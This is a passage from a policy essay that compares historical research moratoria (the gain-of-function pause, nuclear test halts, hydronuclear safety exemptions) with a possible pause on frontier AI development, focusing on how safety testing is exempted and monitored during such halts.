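The government used the time to commission a risk and benefit study of about 1,000 pages and hold public meetings. This was probably a more thorough assessment than the field would have had otherwise, but it mainly analyzed existing evidence. In May 2016, 19 months into the pause, NSABB's working group was still recommending that the government consider a system for collecting data on laboratory accidents, so the pause had not created one of the most basic sources of evidence about the risk.

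The pause in gain-of-function funding was supposed to last about 12 months but lasted 38. NSABB finished its recommendations in June 2016, but funding did not resume until HHS adopted a new review process 18 months later. Projects without an exemption then had to apply again. Some of the research was out of date by that point, according to Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research*.

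Under the new process, officials had to decide whether a project's benefits justified its risks and whether a safer method could answer the question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who supported the pause, pointed out that a researcher can pass the second test by asking a question so specific that only a dangerous experiment can answer it, such as whether one particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets. An AI lab could do the same by asking whether one particular model can learn to build a weapon after extra training.

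The biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby would have preferred to see the new review process working before the pause ended. HHS lists only four projects that went through it. Reviewers approved two with changes and rejected the parts of the other two that would have created more dangerous pathogens.

The dispute continued, and a 2025 executive order led to another suspension. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that a new federal policy would prohibit funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Projects that the ban might cover were to stay paused until NIH set out how the policy would work.

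### Nuclear testing

Nuclear weapons laboratories had a different problem, because their weapons stayed in service while testing stopped. The United States suspended nuclear tests on 31 October 1958. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in November and then stopped.

Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, was concerned about what would happen if a bomb crashed or caught fire. A nuclear weapon uses ordinary high explosive to compress uranium or plutonium. An accident might set off the explosive at a single point, and a weapon is "one-point safe" if this causes no significant nuclear explosion. Older weapons usually kept some or all of the nuclear material apart from the explosive. This was difficult and sometimes impossible in the smaller designs of the late 1950s, so the laboratories had to test whether each complete design was safe. More than a third of the 29 tests Los Alamos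 carried out on such designs between 1955 and 1957 were safety tests, according to *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987).

With no new tests to prepare, the designers studied some puzzling results from the last ones. In June 1959 two of them reported that safety seemed to depend heavily on where in the explosive the detonation began, so a design that had passed when detonated at one point might fail at another. This raised doubts about the safety of four weapon systems that had become operational in 1958, and the military severely restricted how crews could handle weapons.

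This moratorium helped people find a serious safety problem by giving them time to analyse data they already had. They might have found it without a halt, but the laboratory had already produced and deployed designs it believed were safe before anyone understood the results.

#### An exemption measured in pounds

Ordinary calculations could not resolve the problem, so in August 1959 Los Alamos proposed a series of "hydronuclear" experiments. Each would use real explosive but far too little nuclear material for a nuclear explosion. The scientists would start with an amount that could not sustain a chain reaction and add a little more each time, stopping once they could tell how the full weapon would behave.

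President Eisenhower approved the experiments on the condition that none released more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. According to the official message to Los Alamos, this sort of experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium. The first took place on 12 January 1960, less than five months after the proposal. Los Alamos eventually did 35. The largest released the equivalent of 0.4 pounds of explosive, and most released far less.

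The experiments resolved the most urgent safety questions within three months, but the laboratory could not always use the results. For one weapon, it happened to have a safer version that had passed a full nuclear test before the halt, so engineers could modify the existing bombs. For another, scientists worked out a safe design but could not check that it would still explode properly when intended, so the change had to wait until full testing resumed. In 1966, a B-52 carrying the modified bombs crashed at Palomares, Spain, and the explosive in two of them went off without causing a nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been over a thousand times more likely with the original design.

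Los Alamos had also lost much of its testing expertise to other work by the time the safety problem emerged, less than a year into the halt. It had to put together a new team.

The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. It carried out 45 tests in 65 days, so it had almost certainly prepared during the halt. President Kennedy then ordered American laboratories to get ready to test again.

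Thorn and Westervelt conclude that a country relying on nuclear weapons "can get into serious trouble" if it stops testing. They wrote this at Los Alamos, which had an interest in continued testing, and most of the evidence is classified. Their account supports the narrower claim that small experiments can find problems that can't be fully fixed without larger ones. It also shows that some useful safety tests can continue during a halt.

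#### The American halt since 1992

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing again in September 1992. Congress had passed a law that imposed a nine-month moratorium and then allowed up to 15 more tests, mostly to make weapons safer. President Clinton extended the halt in 1993, and the government never carried out any of these tests.

The laboratories instead set up what became the stockpile stewardship programme. Scientists take apart ageing weapons to look for defects, and use computer simulations that they can check against data from more than 1,000 past explosions. They also run "subcritical" experiments, which use explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Each year the laboratories' directors advise the president on whether the weapons are still safe and reliable and whether a nuclear test is needed.

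In this case, a ban on one kind of test led to a large increase in other kinds. But Congress paid billions of dollars a year for the work, and the government still wanted to keep the weapons. The programme also deals mostly with old designs. A simulation that works well for a bomb from the 1980s might be much less reliable for a completely new one.

### What the moratoria have in common

| Moratorium | What it stopped | Who enforced it | Safety experiments | What ended it |
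|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two kinds of experiment | Scientists, voluntarily | No exemption, but a request for research on the hazards | The Asilomar meeting, then NIH guidelines |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | Funding for making three types of virus more dangerous | Federal funders | Exceptions for individual projects | A new review process |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Nuclear weapon tests | Each government | Allowed up to a pound of explosive energy | Soviet tests |
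| US nuclear tests, since 1992 | Explosive tests | Congress and the president | Simulation and subcritical experiments | No end date |

The biologists ended their halt when they had agreed on precautions, and the gain-of-function pause ended when officials finished writing a policy. None of these halts ended because a laboratory had passed a safety test. Safety evidence influenced the rules, but a single laboratory could not shorten the wait by testing more. Nor would more testing let a single laboratory shorten the pause in the American AI bill.

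The time needed to approve a safety experiment varied widely. Los Alamos needed only the president's permission and could work in secret, so it started within months. The polyoma experiment had to get through public hearings and a lawsuit. A secret exemption is faster, but outsiders can't check that it covers only safety work. The Soviet Union had no good way to verify what Los Alamos was doing, and few people outside the laboratory knew about the work until 1976.

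Historians have not counted safety experiments before and during these halts, so it is hard to tell whether the number rose or fell. These cases are also famous and well documented. A moratorium that scientists ignored, or that stopped safety work without anyone complaining, would be much harder to find.

### How well the comparison works for AI

The biggest difference between these moratoria and one on advanced AI is who pays for the research. NIH paid for most of the recombinant DNA research that its guidelines covered, and the weapons laboratories depended completely on the government. Officials could withhold a grant or redirect it to safer work. Frontier AI companies fund their own research with revenue and investment, so a government can stop them only by law and has no grant to redirect towards testing. Even in the 1970s, private biotechnology was outside the federal rules. Stanford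 sought a patent on recombinant DNA during the moratorium, and investors founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

The number of participants also affects whether a moratorium holds. Only three countries had nuclear weapons when the 1958 testing halt began, but France carried out its first test in 1960 while those three were still observing the halt. Recombinant DNA research involved many more people, but they read the same journals and cared about each other's opinions. Few labs develop frontier AI, just as few countries had nuclear weapons in 1958, but many people can modify a released model. The labs also compete for customers, which makes peer pressure less dependable than it was among academic biologists.

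Large nuclear explosions are detectable from far away, and a frontier training run is hard to hide from a regulator who tracks chips and electricity. Hydronuclear experiments were practically invisible, as is fine-tuning a model for a safety test. So in both fields, the work that people designing a moratorium would most want to exempt is also the hardest to monitor from outside.

An AI regulator would probably find it harder than Eisenhower did to separate safety tests from development. According to Thorn and Westervelt, hydronuclear experiments could contribute "essentially nothing" to the design of new boosted weapons, the modern kind. The one-pound limit therefore permitted safety tests but very little weapons development. A computation limit for AI safety tests would permit more development, since even brief fine-tuning can improve a model.

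Subbarao's MERS project is a closer match for AI elicitation. She wanted to make a virus more harmful to mice so that others could test drugs against it, much as testers make a model more willing or able to hack to find out what it might do. In both cases the test requires the dangerous result, and a regulator has to judge the purpose and the precautions. The gain-of-function pause shows that officials can make these judgments project by project, but they had to consider only about 20 projects, and an AI lab may run that many elicitation experiments in a month.

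The nuclear halt is the better guide to AI models already in use. Like the bombs of 1958, released models would stay in service during a pause while their developers continued to find faults in them. Los Alamos could repair one weapon because it had already tested an older, safer version. An AI company could sometimes do the same by going back to an earlier model, if it had kept that model and tested it for the newly discovered fault.
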